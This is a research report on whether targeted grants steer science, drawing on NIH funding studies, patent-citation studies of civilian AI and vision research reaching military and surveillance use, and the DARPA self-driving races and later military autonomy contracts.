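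Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, got round this problem by using a quirk in how the NIH ranks proposals. Committees organised by scientific field judge the proposals, and institutes organised by disease fund them. A committee on cell signalling might rank proposals on cancer, diabetes and heart disease against one another. The National Cancer Institute then collects the cancer proposals from every committee and funds them in order of rank until its budget runs out. Two cancer proposals with the same score can end up with different ranks because one faced stronger competition from work on other diseases, and near the cut-off this chance difference can determine which one is funded.

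In the study's simplified example, cell signalling and tumour physiology each have five cancer proposals close to the funding cut-off. Each proposal requests $2 million, and the two groups have the same average scores. If funding near the cut-off were random, the expected result would be success for half the proposals in each field, or $5 million per field. In the example, cell signalling gets two grants and tumour physiology gets three. Cell signalling therefore receives $1 million less than expected and tumour physiology receives a $1 million windfall, for reasons unrelated to the promise of the work.

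Azoulay and colleagues calculated these windfalls from the 25 proposals on either side of each institute's cut-off, using data on 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the year before or after, as one would expect if windfalls were close to random. They then counted all the company patents in related science, including patents that made no use of NIH research, and identified the related science with the same text-matching algorithm that Myers used. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more company patents, whereas the total would not have changed if NIH grants had merely replaced company money.

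With a standard error of about 1.4, the figure has a 95 per cent range from roughly zero to a little over five, so the windfall estimate alone barely rules out complete crowding out. A more conventional comparison, which adjusts for lasting differences between areas and for changes over time in each disease and each science, gives 3.2 patents with a much narrower range. That method is more vulnerable to the Gleevec problem, but the agreement between the two makes complete crowding out unlikely. Companies may still have withdrawn some money, as long as the new public research made up for it.

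This evidence is more useful for judging the effects of spending than for judging whether funders can steer research. Azoulay and colleagues left out grants from targeted calls because temporary panels review them. Windfalls also go to proposals that scientists have already written, so they show what happens when existing plans get funded but can't show whether money attracts people from other fields. The evidence from targeted calls on that question is discouraging.

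### Clean cars, where steering worked

The car industry is the best-studied case of steering inventors towards a substitute. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) sorted car patents from 80 countries over several decades into clean ones, such as those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty ones for internal combustion engines. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. The path dependence described earlier came partly from carmakers' own past work and partly from the knowledge that had accumulated around them.

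The fall in dirty patents matters most to a funder worried about harmful uses, because it means that inventors shifted effort away from dirty technology rather than only doing more work overall. But the firms were responding to fuel prices, not research grants. Expensive petrol gives drivers a reason to buy a different kind of car, which reduces what a carmaker can earn from a better petrol engine. A crop-monitoring grant has no such effect on military demand. The car study is therefore strong evidence that inventors respond when the market for a harmful product shrinks, but weaker evidence that they respond to funding for a harmless alternative.

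Demand may not have such a strong effect everywhere. Hötte (2023), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, followed 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012, using records of what they bought from one another and which patents they cited. Market growth did not lead an industry to invent more, but advances in the industries whose patents it drew on did. The two studies don't directly conflict, since one concerns a choice between rival products within an industry and the other concerns the growth of whole industries.

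Hötte's result gives some support to funders who try to advance a field by adding to its knowledge. But new knowledge advances every industry that draws on it, including those the funder didn't have in mind. Hötte also finds path dependence in patenting, strong enough that a lead in invention tends to grow. If civilian and military work draw on the same knowledge, either could pull ahead.

### Where the results end up

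Politicians and scientists in Washington have argued since the 1940s about whether the results of medical research stay within the area its funder chose. Patient groups and members of Congress want money for particular diseases. NIH leaders have usually replied that research on one disease can lead to discoveries about another, an answer that also protects their freedom to choose what to fund. In 1997 the agency's director, Harold Varmus, wrote that "research aimed in one direction frequently provides benefits in an unexpected direction."

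*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 90,962 NIH grants that began between 2008 and 2016. At the request of Congress, the NIH labels each grant with categories from a standard list, which now has 293 diseases, conditions and areas of research. The agency doesn't label the resulting papers, so the researchers trained a program on the grants' abstracts and labels and used it to label the papers. They then looked for categories on each paper that were missing from its grant. They compared 1.25 million grant-paper pairs, which cover about 716,000 different papers because several grants can support the same one.

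Some of the NIH's categories are almost identical, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so the study also merged the categories into 32 groups. The program also makes mistakes, so the study ran a simulation that removed new categories at random, in proportion to the program's error rate for each category.

| | NIH categories as they stand | After merging similar categories |
|---|---|---|
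| Papers with at least one category absent from the grant | 70% | 58% |
| The same, after allowing for labelling errors | 66% | 55% |
| Average share of a paper's categories absent from the grant | 40% | 33% |
| Papers with no category in common with the grant | 13% | 11% |

The first row is weaker evidence of failed targeting than it sounds, because a paper counts as straying if even one of its labels is new. A diabetes grant that leads to a paper on diabetes and kidney disease would count. The last row is closer to what most people mean by missing the target, and only about one paper in eight falls into it. Aslan and colleagues accept both readings and say their results support both advocates and critics of targeting.

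To check the program, two experts classified 38 pairs of disease grants and papers by hand, using an international list of diseases. They agreed with the program on 18 of the 19 pairs in which it had found a new disease, but thought that four of the other 19 also contained one. The sample is small, but it suggests that the program, if anything, undercounted the drift. A more serious limit is that scientists may have expected their work to involve a category even if the grant's abstract didn't mention it.

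Patents show a similar pattern. Azoulay and colleagues assigned each company patent to the NIH institute that had funded the largest share of the research it cited. Judging by the windfalls, an extra $10 million for one disease area led to 1.4 more patents in that area and 2.2 more in other areas, so about 60 per cent of the gain was in other areas. The conventional comparison gives 2.7 and 2.3, which puts that share at just under half. The paired figures add up to more than the study's totals, so neither share is exact. A fair summary is that about half of the extra patents were outside the funded area, where an area is as broad as cancer or heart disease.

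Results also seem to reach companies faster than they used to. Of the grants that the NIH made between 1980 and 1985, only 20 per cent had produced research that a patent cited within ten years. For grants from 1991 to 1995, the share was on track to reach nearly 40 per cent. The change could mean that the agency became better at turning science into products, or only that companies began to seek patents earlier. If transfer really has become faster, funders can rely less on a delay before other fields catch up.

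### Why targeted grants strayed slightly more

In the Aslan data, research funded through targeted calls departed from its original topic more often than research funded through open competitions, contrary to what one would expect. Papers from targeted calls were about four percentage points more likely to have a category that their grant lacked, after adjustment for the grant's size, its initial number of categories and the institute that funded it. Adjusting for the type of grant reduced the difference to just under three points. Among the NIH's standard research grants alone, the difference was between three and four points.

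The study does not test why, but one possible reason is that the NIH uses targeted calls for work whose results are especially hard to predict. Myers quotes Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, as saying that the institute issued such calls to support "innovation and high-risk science" that might suffer in ordinary review, and to open up neglected fields. Calls that originate in Congress have other aims, and Aslan and colleagues suggest that future work should separate the two kinds.

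Another possible explanation is that scientists are reluctant to change direction. An applicant can describe a project in the terms of the call, win the grant and then keep publishing on the subject that always interested them most. The papers would then be classified under categories from the scientist's old field that the proposal had played down. If this is common, a funder who reads only the proposals will overestimate how many scientists changed subject because of the money.

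Grants that focused on a disease stayed slightly closer to their targets. On average, the share of new categories in a paper was three to four percentage points lower for these grants than for others. The difference is probably small because basic research concerns processes that many diseases share. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of the National Cancer Institute paying for a study of cell division in frog embryos, which could also help people who work on ageing or tissue regeneration. But the advantage disappeared among the NIH's standard research grants alone, where disease-focused grants were nearly two percentage points more likely to lead to a paper with at least one new category.

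All of these differences are small compared with the overall rate of 70 per cent. The wording of the funding competition seems to have little effect on whether medical research strays into new categories. Time also has a modest effect. The chance that a paper carried a new category rose by just under one percentage point for each year after its grant began.

### What scientists say about changing course

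In *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn describes interviews with 21 biomedical scientists about what happens between winning a grant and publishing the results. Almost all mentioned lucky discoveries, and several said these came out of failures. Some changes of direction came from outside, as when institutions moved malaria researchers to COVID-19. Many of the scientists who chose to change course could do so only because their funding gave them some protected space. Shortages of laboratory materials and capacity sometimes closed off options for work on diseases of poor countries.

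Collaboration was another strong influence, as much through chance meetings and shared data as through formal partnerships. One scientist compared some funders to trains, which can only reach the end of the line, and others to jeeps, which can explore the country around it.

Coburn wants funders to tolerate failure more and let grants change direction. This is sensible advice for medicine, where a cancer grant that helps people with heart disease is a bonus. A funder who fears harmful uses would want to keep at least some grants narrow, and would have to weigh the added safety against the discoveries given up. Coburn also warns that anyone who wants to set the direction of research will probably have to do more than aim money at a problem, because many influences on a project lie outside the terms of the grant. A study of 21 volunteers can't show how common each influence is, but it helps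 explain why targeted calls have so little effect on what scientists eventually publish.

HIV is a useful case because it is a single, clearly defined disease. Yaqub, Coburn and Moore (2024) studied its funding in *Research-targeting, spillovers, and the direction of science*. Coburn cites that study, the one by Aslan and colleagues, and another on four diseases as evidence that research in one area leads to advances in another more than half the time. But the Aslan study counted labels on papers, so "advances" overstates what it measured. A new label may mark an important discovery or only a sentence in an abstract about a second group of patients.

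### How far this applies to AI

Companies outspend grant-makers by a much wider margin in AI than in medicine. According to figures that Azoulay and colleagues cite, the NIH paid for 28 per cent of US medical research in 2008, and drug, biotechnology and medical device companies together paid for 59 per cent. A foundation that wants to attract AI researchers has to compete with company salaries and computing budgets, so researchers are probably harder to redirect than the NIH data suggest. The foundation is also more likely to pay for something that a company would have built anyway, unless it chooses work that companies neglect.

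Changing subject may be easier in AI, however. Biologists stay in their fields partly because of equipment, and Myers notes that a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. An AI researcher can use the same computers and much of the same code on crops, traffic or hospital scans. Such projects would get a low similarity score, because they share common methods but few unusual subjects, yet the researcher might find the move easy. If so, AI funders can redirect researchers more cheaply than the NIH can, and a defence ministry can then redirect them again at a similarly low price.

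The medical figures for straying count papers and patents, whereas the transfer rate, σ, compares amounts of progress. The figures are therefore not estimates of σ, because one important result can matter more than a thousand minor ones. Most of the new categories are also harmless or welcome.

Suppose a crop-monitoring programme publishes 100 papers, and 58 of them touch on a topic outside the grant. If the other topics are forestry, insect counts and rainfall, the programme has moved far from its subject without producing anything of military use. Now suppose one of the remaining 42 papers, entirely about wheat, releases a program that can learn to find any small object in an aerial photograph. The NIH's kind of measure would count that paper as fully on target, yet a military laboratory could still use its program.

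## What patent and citation studies show about civilian research in military and surveillance use

The medical studies counted papers that strayed from their topic, whether or not the new topic was harmful. Patents allow a more direct test, because a patent on a gun sight or a face scanner describes what the invention does. Researchers who have traced civilian work into such patents report anything from no transfer to transfer from most of a field, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted.

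### What a citation can trace

Patents list earlier patents and papers on similar subjects because inventors have to show that their inventions are new. Researchers treat each citation as a possible sign that the new invention drew on the earlier work. Caviggioli, De Marco and Scellato (2020), in *Investigating the capabilities and the competitiveness of the EU*, give the example of a military patent on a bullet-proof tyre that cites a civilian patent on a hollow foam tyre. The military inventor may well have built on the civilian design.

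Patent offices also sort inventions into classes. In the international system, class F41 covers weapons and F42 covers ammunition and blasting, so a researcher can count how often patents in those classes cite patents in other classes. Companies often file one invention in several countries, so some studies group those filings into a "patent family" and count it once.

Many patent citations do not mean that the inventor used the cited work. Patent examiners add some of them, and applicants can have legal reasons to include or omit a document. *Dual use inventions* (Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues, 2022) mentions a survey of inventors with patents from 1985 to 1993, in which only about half of the citations corresponded to a flow of knowledge.

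Research can also be used without being cited. Governments keep some patents secret, and companies may prefer to hide an invention rather than patent it. A contractor who downloads a vision program and adapts it for a drone may never file a patent application. Nobody knows whether this uncited use is larger or smaller than the overcount from citations that don't reflect real use. The missing cases probably include many of the most sensitive weapons, which are the ones a cautious funder most wants to know about.

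### Computer vision and surveillance patents

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues traced research on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, to the patents that cite it. They collected more than 19,000 papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at the field's leading conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite this research. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025.

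A team of six first read 100 papers from 2010 onwards, each paired with a patent that cited it. For each document, they recorded the most specific kind of information about people that the technology extracts.

| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
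| Other traces of people's lives, such as preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

The top four rows add up to 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents, matching the figures in *Nature*'s press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. With samples of 100, the true shares could be six or seven points higher or lower. Every paper in the sample had led to a patent, so the figures cover only vision research that somebody found commercially useful.

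The team found that many authors use "objects" to include people, which can hide a paper's subject. One paper on classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but one of its figures lists "person" and "person sitting" among the categories in tiny type. A funder who read only the abstract would have missed this.

Kalluri and colleagues searched the patents in the full collection for nearly 60 words and phrases that they took as signs of surveillance. They counted a patent with any of these terms as a surveillance patent, and a paper as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cited it. Patents cited 664 of the conference papers from the 1990s, and surveillance patents cited about 330 of those, or 50 per cent. Patents cited 2,327 of the papers from the 2010s, and surveillance patents cited about 1,840 of those, or 79 per cent. The figures for the 2010s leave out 2018 and 2019,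 because a patent typically appears three or four years after the paper it draws on.

In 74 per cent of institutions, 83 per cent of countries and 69 per cent of subfields, surveillance patents had cited most of the papers that were cited by any patent. These figures cover only institutions, countries and subfields with at least ten patent-cited papers. Surveillance patents also cited research from subfields with no obvious connection to people, such as computer graphics. A funder who chooses an innocent-sounding topic within computer vision may therefore still support surveillance, though in nearly a third of subfields the share of papers cited by surveillance patents fell short of a majority.

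### How broad the definition is

Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance as gathering, extracting or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. This could include a camera that helps a car brake before it hits a pedestrian, though many readers would not call that surveillance. They argue that the mere possibility of monitoring can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves, and a program that detects pedestrians for a car could also detect them for the police.

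The word list is also broad. It includes "surveillance", "prison" and "facial recognition", but also "ad", "hand", "man", "office", "street" and "recommend". A patent on a crop scanner could count because it describes a device that a farmer holds in one hand. The team checked each word by reading ten patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. Ten is a small sample, because a word that is misleading in one patent out of five would still show no errors about one time in ten.

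Other flaws make the count too low. Over 99 per cent of the patent-to-paper links in the database are correct, but it contains only 78 per cent of those that exist. For a few patents, the team could search only the abstract, and patents that call people "objects" may contain none of the search terms.

A paper counts as used in surveillance if just one patent citing it contains an indicator word, so papers cited by more patents are more likely to count. Just over 11,000 of the 23,000 patents, slightly less than half, contained an indicator word. If half of all patents contained one purely by chance, a paper with one citing patent would have a 50 per cent chance of counting, a paper with two would have a 75 per cent chance, and a paper with three would have an 88 per cent chance. The rise from 50 to 79 per cent could therefore come partly from more patents citing each paper, and the comparison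 does not adjust for this. However, paper titles provide separate evidence that the field changed. Words such as "shape" and "edge" were typical of titles in the 1990s, while "person" and "action" were typical of the 2010s.

*Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses a narrower category. It covers only "visual surveillance research", meaning algorithms such as facial recognition that could be used to monitor individuals or groups. CSET notes that only a small part of vision research may bear on any particular concern, and that people often use even these algorithms for harmless purposes, such as tagging friends in photographs. This category is closer to the concern of a funder who fears police states. The 79 per cent figure combines that concern with advertising, shopping and war, so a funder can't tell from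 it how much research reached any one of them.

### AI and weapons patents in Europe

Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022), in *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, looked for a direct connection between AI and weapons. They searched for patents from European Union countries between January 2008 and June 2018 in the two weapons classes and in G06N, a class for computing methods that include neural networks. Of the 5,365 patents they found, 724 cited other patents, with 2,438 citations in total. Weapons patents made 1,890 of these and AI patents made 524. None of the citations connected the two fields in either direction.

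They then compared companies instead of classes, using German patents and counting a company as military if it had large arms sales. Again they found almost no exchange. Three citations ran from civilian companies' AI patents to defence companies, and the only citation between two defence companies was from Airbus to Lockheed Martin. The arms maker Rheinmetall cited its own patents 231 times.

The absence of any citation to G06N, an AI patent class, among the 1,890 citations is good evidence that weapons patents in Europe rarely cited that class. If the citations were a random sample, finding none would be consistent with a true share of up to about 0.16 per cent. But G06N patents were a very small part of everything a weapons maker could cite, so we would expect few citations to them even if knowledge moved freely. Patent offices also put much image analysis in other classes, and the study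 left out aerospace, so a patent for a drone that recognises tanks could draw on civilian AI without being counted. Most of the study period also came before deep learning was widely used.

Schmid and colleagues conclude that people who assess dual-use risks should look beyond patents. They also examined 13 documents from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute with both civilian and military divisions. The documents are not a representative sample, but they show the institute working for both kinds of customer. An engineer who moves between two such projects can take a method along without a patent. The company data are consistent with this, since the few defence companies that worked on AI held patents in both AI and weapons.

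### The civilian knowledge behind defence patents

Another approach is to look at what defence companies cite. Acosta, Coronado and colleagues (2020), in *Civil-Military Patents and Technological Knowledge Flows into the Leading Defense Firms*, studied 106,181 patent applications by 71 of the world's largest arms sellers from 2002 to 2011. Of the 241,571 citations in these applications, 96 per cent were to civilian patents, but only 0.16 per cent of the citations to civilian patents came from military patents.

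Both figures depend on how the study defines civilian and military patents. It treats a patent as civilian if it has no weapons code, and by this definition 94 per cent of these companies' own patents are civilian, including 93 per cent of Lockheed Martin's. General Electric and Hewlett-Packard are also on the list, so many of the citations come from patents on ordinary engines and computers. The study counts a patent as military only if all its codes are weapons codes. If a missile patent also has a code for optics or computing, the study classes it as "mixed" and leaves it out of the count. This excludes the weapons most likely to draw on civilian electronics.

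The 0.16 per cent is also a share of all citations to civilian patents, most of which are unrelated to weapons. A funder might prefer to know how much of the knowledge in weapons patents is civilian. The study's totals imply that at least 6 per cent of the classified citations in purely military patents were to civilian ones, nearly 40 times the published share.

The 2020 report by Caviggioli and colleagues for the European Commission has a much broader scope. It covers about 10 million patent families from 2002 to 2015 and includes most large patent offices except China's. A family counts as military if it has a weapons-related code, belongs to an organisation that earns at least half its revenue from arms, or contains a military keyword. By these criteria, 85,034 families (0.9 per cent) were military. Military patents had cited 1.4 per cent of the civilian families.

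That share looks low partly because there are few military patents that could cite civilian ones, and partly because about 40 per cent of civilian families received no citations at all. Among civilian families with at least one citation, the military share is about 2.4 per cent. Military patents, however, draw mostly on knowledge from outside the military classes. Patents outside those classes received about 86 per cent of the citations in military patents between 2002 and 2008, and about 83 per cent between 2009 and 2015.

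Knowledge also flows from military to civilian use. In *Dual use inventions*, Caviggioli and colleagues found that civilian patents had cited 42 per cent of military patent families. But there are over 100 times as many civilian patents, so this does not mean that civilian companies borrow more readily than military companies. After adjusting for the sizes of the two groups, the 2020 report found that transfer from civilian to military use was 3.6 times as common as the reverse.

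Jon Schmid's *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017) found no difference in how fast military and civilian technologies spread. The study counted citations from all kinds of patents together, so it can't show how often knowledge passed between military and civilian technologies. It does suggest that a military origin does little to hinder later use, and there is little reason to expect a civilian origin to hinder it more.

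The most recent of these studies, Wang's *Guns and Butter* (2025), uses 116,097 defence patents published between 2012 and 2022 to compare the United States with China. Wang concludes that the American defence sector is better placed to draw on civilian technology, while China generates plenty of exchange, but inefficiently. Wang calls the measure noisy, and it counts only transfer within one country, so it would miss much of the military use of European research. The 2020 Caviggioli report found that only 36 per cent of military citations to civilian inventions from the European Union came from within the Union, compared with 42 per cent of civilian citations. A European funder's results may therefore be more likely to help a foreign army than a European one.

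### Why the results look so different

The main results barely overlap in what they measure.

| Study | Starting point | What counts as transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalluri and colleagues | Vision papers from the 2010s that patents cite | At least one citing patent contains an indicator word | 79% |
| Schmid and colleagues | Citations in European weapons patents | The cited patent is in one AI class | 0% |
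| Acosta and colleagues | Large arms sellers' citations to civilian patents | The citing patent has only weapons codes | 0.16% |
| Caviggioli and colleagues, from the civilian side | Civilian patent families | At least one military family cites it | 1.4% |
| Caviggioli and colleagues, from the military side | Citations in military patents | The cited patent is outside the military classes | 83–86% |

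A hypothetical case shows how much a study's method matters. A university group publishes a conference paper on finding small objects in aerial photographs. A farm machinery company cites the paper in a patent on a crop scanner, and an arms company then cites that patent in its own patent on a targeting camera.

Kalluri and colleagues look only at patents that cite a paper directly, so they would ignore the targeting camera. They would count the paper as used in surveillance if the crop scanner's patent contained a word such as "security". Schmid and colleagues would record a transfer only if the scanner's patent were in the AI class and the camera's in a weapons class. Acosta and colleagues would exclude the camera's patent if it had an imaging code. In the Turin data, the camera's patent would count whatever its codes, because an arms company owns it, but the university paper would not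 appear.

The studies also cover different fields and dates, and vision research concerns people far more often than the average patent does. The share of civilian inventions that military patents cited within five years fell slightly, from 1.6 per cent in 2002 to 1.3 per cent in 2009, while surveillance patents were using a growing share of vision papers. Both trends can be true because the Turin figure covers everything from engines to food and stops before deep learning took off. The Turin researchers suggest that defence companies may have brought civilian skills in-house, which would reduce citations to outsiders without reducing the use of civilian knowledge.

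### What a funder can infer about one domain

The Turin data are the most useful for comparing domains because every field was measured the same way. Military patents had cited 3.6 per cent of civilian inventions in telecommunications, 0.8 per cent in pharmaceuticals and 0.3 per cent in food chemistry. A funder worried about conventional weapons therefore has some reason to expect less transfer from a food project than from a radio project. Noise alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large, though fields may also differ in secrecy and in how freely inventors cite one another.

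The low figure for pharmaceuticals does not show that the risk from toxins is low, because a group that designs a poison in secret will not patent it. Defence patents can reveal something about harms from products that companies sell openly to governments, such as armed drones, but almost nothing about harms that people commit covertly.

Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Military patents cited 4.7 per cent of civilian inventions first filed in the United States, but only 0.6 per cent of those first filed in Japan. America's large defence industry probably explains part of this gap. But Japanese companies also tend to split their work into more patents with fewer claims each, which inflates the count of Japanese inventions, and inventors may prefer to cite documents in their own language.

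Like the medical figures, these percentages are not estimates of the transfer rate, σ. We cannot tell from a citation how much time the civilian work saved a weapons designer, or whether another civilian invention would have served just as well.

A ranking of domains is still useful, but it can't show whether a particular grant is safe, because the transfer rate a funder can tolerate differs by field. Even if telecommunications had 4.5 times the transfer rate of pharmaceuticals, both rates could be tolerable, or both could be too high.

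The rate may also depend on who is able to use the knowledge. Acosta and colleagues found that companies with more military patents per dollar of arms sales made more use of civilian knowledge in their weapons patents, while strength in civilian patenting made no clear difference. Part of this link is almost automatic, because a company with more military patents has more patents that can cite civilian ones. But the same crop-monitoring paper would plausibly be more useful to a country with skilled drone makers than to one without them.

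A funder considering a specific domain, such as crop monitoring, could get better information by having people read patents, as part of the vision study did. Staff could collect the patents that cite the last ten years of research in the field, read 100 chosen at random, and sort them into weapons, policing, advertising and harmless uses. If five were military, the true share would probably lie between about 2 and 11 per cent. That is precise enough to tell a field with 5 per cent from one with 30, but not to distinguish fields with similar shares. The readers would also see what the military inventors took from the civilian work, and could ask a specialist how much longer the inventions would have taken without it.

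## How autonomous driving and drone technology moved between civilian and military use

The history of a single technology can show which people, programs and machines moved between civilian and military use, and when, which patent citations mostly miss. Today's robotaxis grew out of a race that the US military organised because it wanted driverless trucks, yet the military is only now buying its first few self-driving vehicles. The small drones that both armies fly over Ukraine grew largely out of a hobby.

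### A race for army trucks

In *Public Law 106-398* (2000), its defence authorisation act for 2001, the US Congress set a goal that a third of the country's operational ground combat vehicles would be uncrewed by 2015. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, responded with a race across the Mojave Desert (Buntz, 2025, *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*).

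DARPA hoped that driverless vehicles would eventually replace soldiers in dangerous work such as supply convoys, according to its retrospective (DARPA, 2014). It also wanted ideas from people outside the usual defence companies. In its first race, in March 2004, vehicles that had passed qualifying tests had to cover 142 miles in under ten hours with nobody steering. The best of them travelled 7.5 miles before getting stuck on a rock. The next day DARPA announced a second race, which 195 teams entered.

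| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of streets on a former air base |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million, Stanford | $2 million, Carnegie Mellon |

Stanford's car, a Volkswagen called Stanley, won the 2005 race mainly through its software. Team members drove it by hand while lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, confirmed which nearby ground was drivable. The computer then learned to find similar ground further ahead in the camera image, as the team's engineers explain in Smithsonian magazine's *How a Blue SUV Named Stanley Revolutionized Driverless Car Technology*. Stanley also had to correct the route it was given, because the GPS points did not match the safe part of the track on a cliff road late in the course. In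 many places there, an error of 66 centimetres to the left would have been fatal.

The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, took place among moving traffic. DARPA sent 150 officials with copies of the California driver's handbook to judge it, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007). Stanford came second and won $1 million, and Virginia Tech came third and won $500,000 (Virginia Tech, 2007). Across the races, DARPA paid out $5.5 million in prizes. That is small compared with what companies later spent, but it excludes the cost of staging the races and the teams' own expenses.

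Many of the competitors went on to build self-driving cars for civilian use. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo. Mike Montemerlo, who ran Stanley's software, also works at Waymo. People from Carnegie Mellon helped start the robotaxi companies Cruise and Zoox. The races also led David Hall of Velodyne to develop a spinning lidar, which cost $75,000 in 2007. Competition has since brought the price of lidar down to a few hundred dollars. By mid-2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week, according to Buntz, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, 2026).

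A few competitors stayed closer to the original purpose. By 2014, TORC Robotics, which finished the 2007 course, and Oshkosh Defense, whose truck raced in 2004, were both working on vehicles for the Marine Corps. But the armed forces fell far short of the goal that Congress had set. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* reports that Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, called the goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too difficult.

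It is hard to say how much of the civilian industry would exist without the races. Thrun calls the 2005 race the "birth moment" of the modern self-driving car, but he won it and may not be impartial. Mercedes had already tested a self-driving van on roads in 1986, and Montemerlo recalls a lot of earlier research, much of it on automated highways. DARPA concedes that the effect is not easy to quantify. The most plausible account is that the races overcame a coordination failure by bringing scattered groups together for a shared test. This may have advanced the industry by several years, but nobody has produced a good estimate.

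DARPA got researchers to work on the problem it chose, but it had little control over who would benefit first. By 2007, the judges of its race for driverless cars were scoring them on California traffic law, so a team that prepared well was also developing technology that a taxi service would need. Cities were also a much larger market, with millions of passengers, than the army, which offered a few prototype contracts.

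### Why armies waited

A robotaxi company can pick a city with good weather and wide streets, map it in advance and keep its cars inside the mapped area. Detailed driving maps include lanes and traffic signs and are accurate to between 5 and 10 centimetres, whereas Stanley followed GPS points accurate to between 5 and 10 metres. An army has to cross whatever ground lies between it and its objective. That ground may lack a detailed map, and shelling can change it overnight.

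Military use adds difficulties that self-driving taxis don't face. Army Technology pointed out 15 years after the first race that trained crews drive armoured vehicles across country at high speed, and that a robot that can't keep up is of little use to them. If a person supervises the robot by radio, an enemy may jam the signal or take control of the vehicle. An enemy can also detect the light that lidar emits. Tall grass can look like a solid obstacle to the robot's sensors, while a ditch behind it may not show up.

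Rough ground alone does not explain the delay, because driverless trucks already work off-road. Komatsu's have hauled more than 10 billion tonnes of material and Caterpillar's about 9.3 billion, mostly at mines. The trucks can handle a mine's dirt tracks and steep slopes because the surroundings have been made predictable. The owner controls who enters, the trucks repeat the same routes thousands of times, and there is no enemy on the site.

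The army would have found it hard to adopt even a perfect self-driving truck. Timothy Grayson, a DARPA official who judged the original races, explains why in *DARPA Challenges Drive Dual-Use Innovation*, an article from the optics society SPIE. A supply truck has to work with several command systems, each built differently, and soldiers in the convoy need training to drive alongside it. A new camera may produce images in a format that older equipment can't read. The military also usually wants proof that new equipment is reliable and secure before connecting it.

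These problems combined in the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes a plan for light, medium and heavy versions. The Army later narrowed the plan to the light version, then replaced that with a single common vehicle. Soldiers were to receive it in 2028. After a test of off-road driving software in June 2024, an official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy." The Army had also made the vehicle dependent on driving software developed in-house, which even the software's supporters thought was not ready.

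In spring 2025 Textron won the competition to build the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, but the Army then dropped the award, as Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition* reports. An Army source objected to paying one company "almost $3 million per copy". The Army later restarted and revised the programme, capping the price at $650,000 per vehicle.

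The official's remark about off-road driving is particularly informative because Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless cars in several cities. If skill on city streets transferred easily to open country, better software should have been available to the Army by then. But one official's remark about one test is limited evidence, and the programme's history makes it impossible to tell how much of the problem came from weak technology and how much from poor purchasing decisions.

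### What came back from the road

Some technology did return to the military. In 2022 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that looks for useful commercial products, hired the self-driving truck company Kodiak to work on the combat vehicle. Kevin O'Brien of the unit said it wanted to bring "matured technologies back" into the Defense Department, according to Transport Topics' *Kodiak Robotics Wins Army Self-Driving Contract*. The contract was worth up to $49.9 million, according to Harshberger's *Army Moves on Self-Driving Battlefield Vehicles With Award*, and Kodiak later said it had received $30 million.

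Kodiak AI is the clearest example of a company moving civilian driving software into military use. It built a simulation of self-driving vehicles for an Air Force base in Delaware. Truck & Off-Highway Engineering reports that Kodiak's first military prototype, a Ford pickup, ran the same software as its long-haul trucks and differed mainly in having tougher sensor housings. In February 2026 the Marine Corps awarded the company a contract to put its driving system on a vehicle that carries a launcher for two anti-ship missiles. The software does not aim the missiles, but it makes the weapon easier to move without putting a crew at risk.

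The same Marine programme had already hired Forterra, another driverless-vehicle company, in January 2025. Breaking Defense's *Kodiak AI lands Marine Corps deal to add driverless tech* (2026) reports that the Marines invested $30 million in Forterra's system. Congress provided $59 million for the programme's "autonomy kits" in 2026, about twice what the Pentagon had requested.

Applied Intuition sells simulation and other tools for developing vehicle software, and its customers include 18 of the 20 largest carmakers. The company's *Making Military Vehicles Intelligent* (2025) describes how its engineers made an Army squad vehicle autonomous in ten days. The vehicle was little more than a frame of welded pipes, so they had to protect the sensors from the weather and fit a robot to work the steering wheel and pedals. Soldiers in Louisiana then used it for two weeks to carry supplies and scout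 ahead, while the engineers fixed faults and updated the software on site.

The company spent the ten days installing off-road software it already had, which came from years of earlier work. This suggests that once such software exists, fitting it to a military vehicle need not take long. However, an exercise with engineers standing by does not show that the vehicle would keep working in a war.

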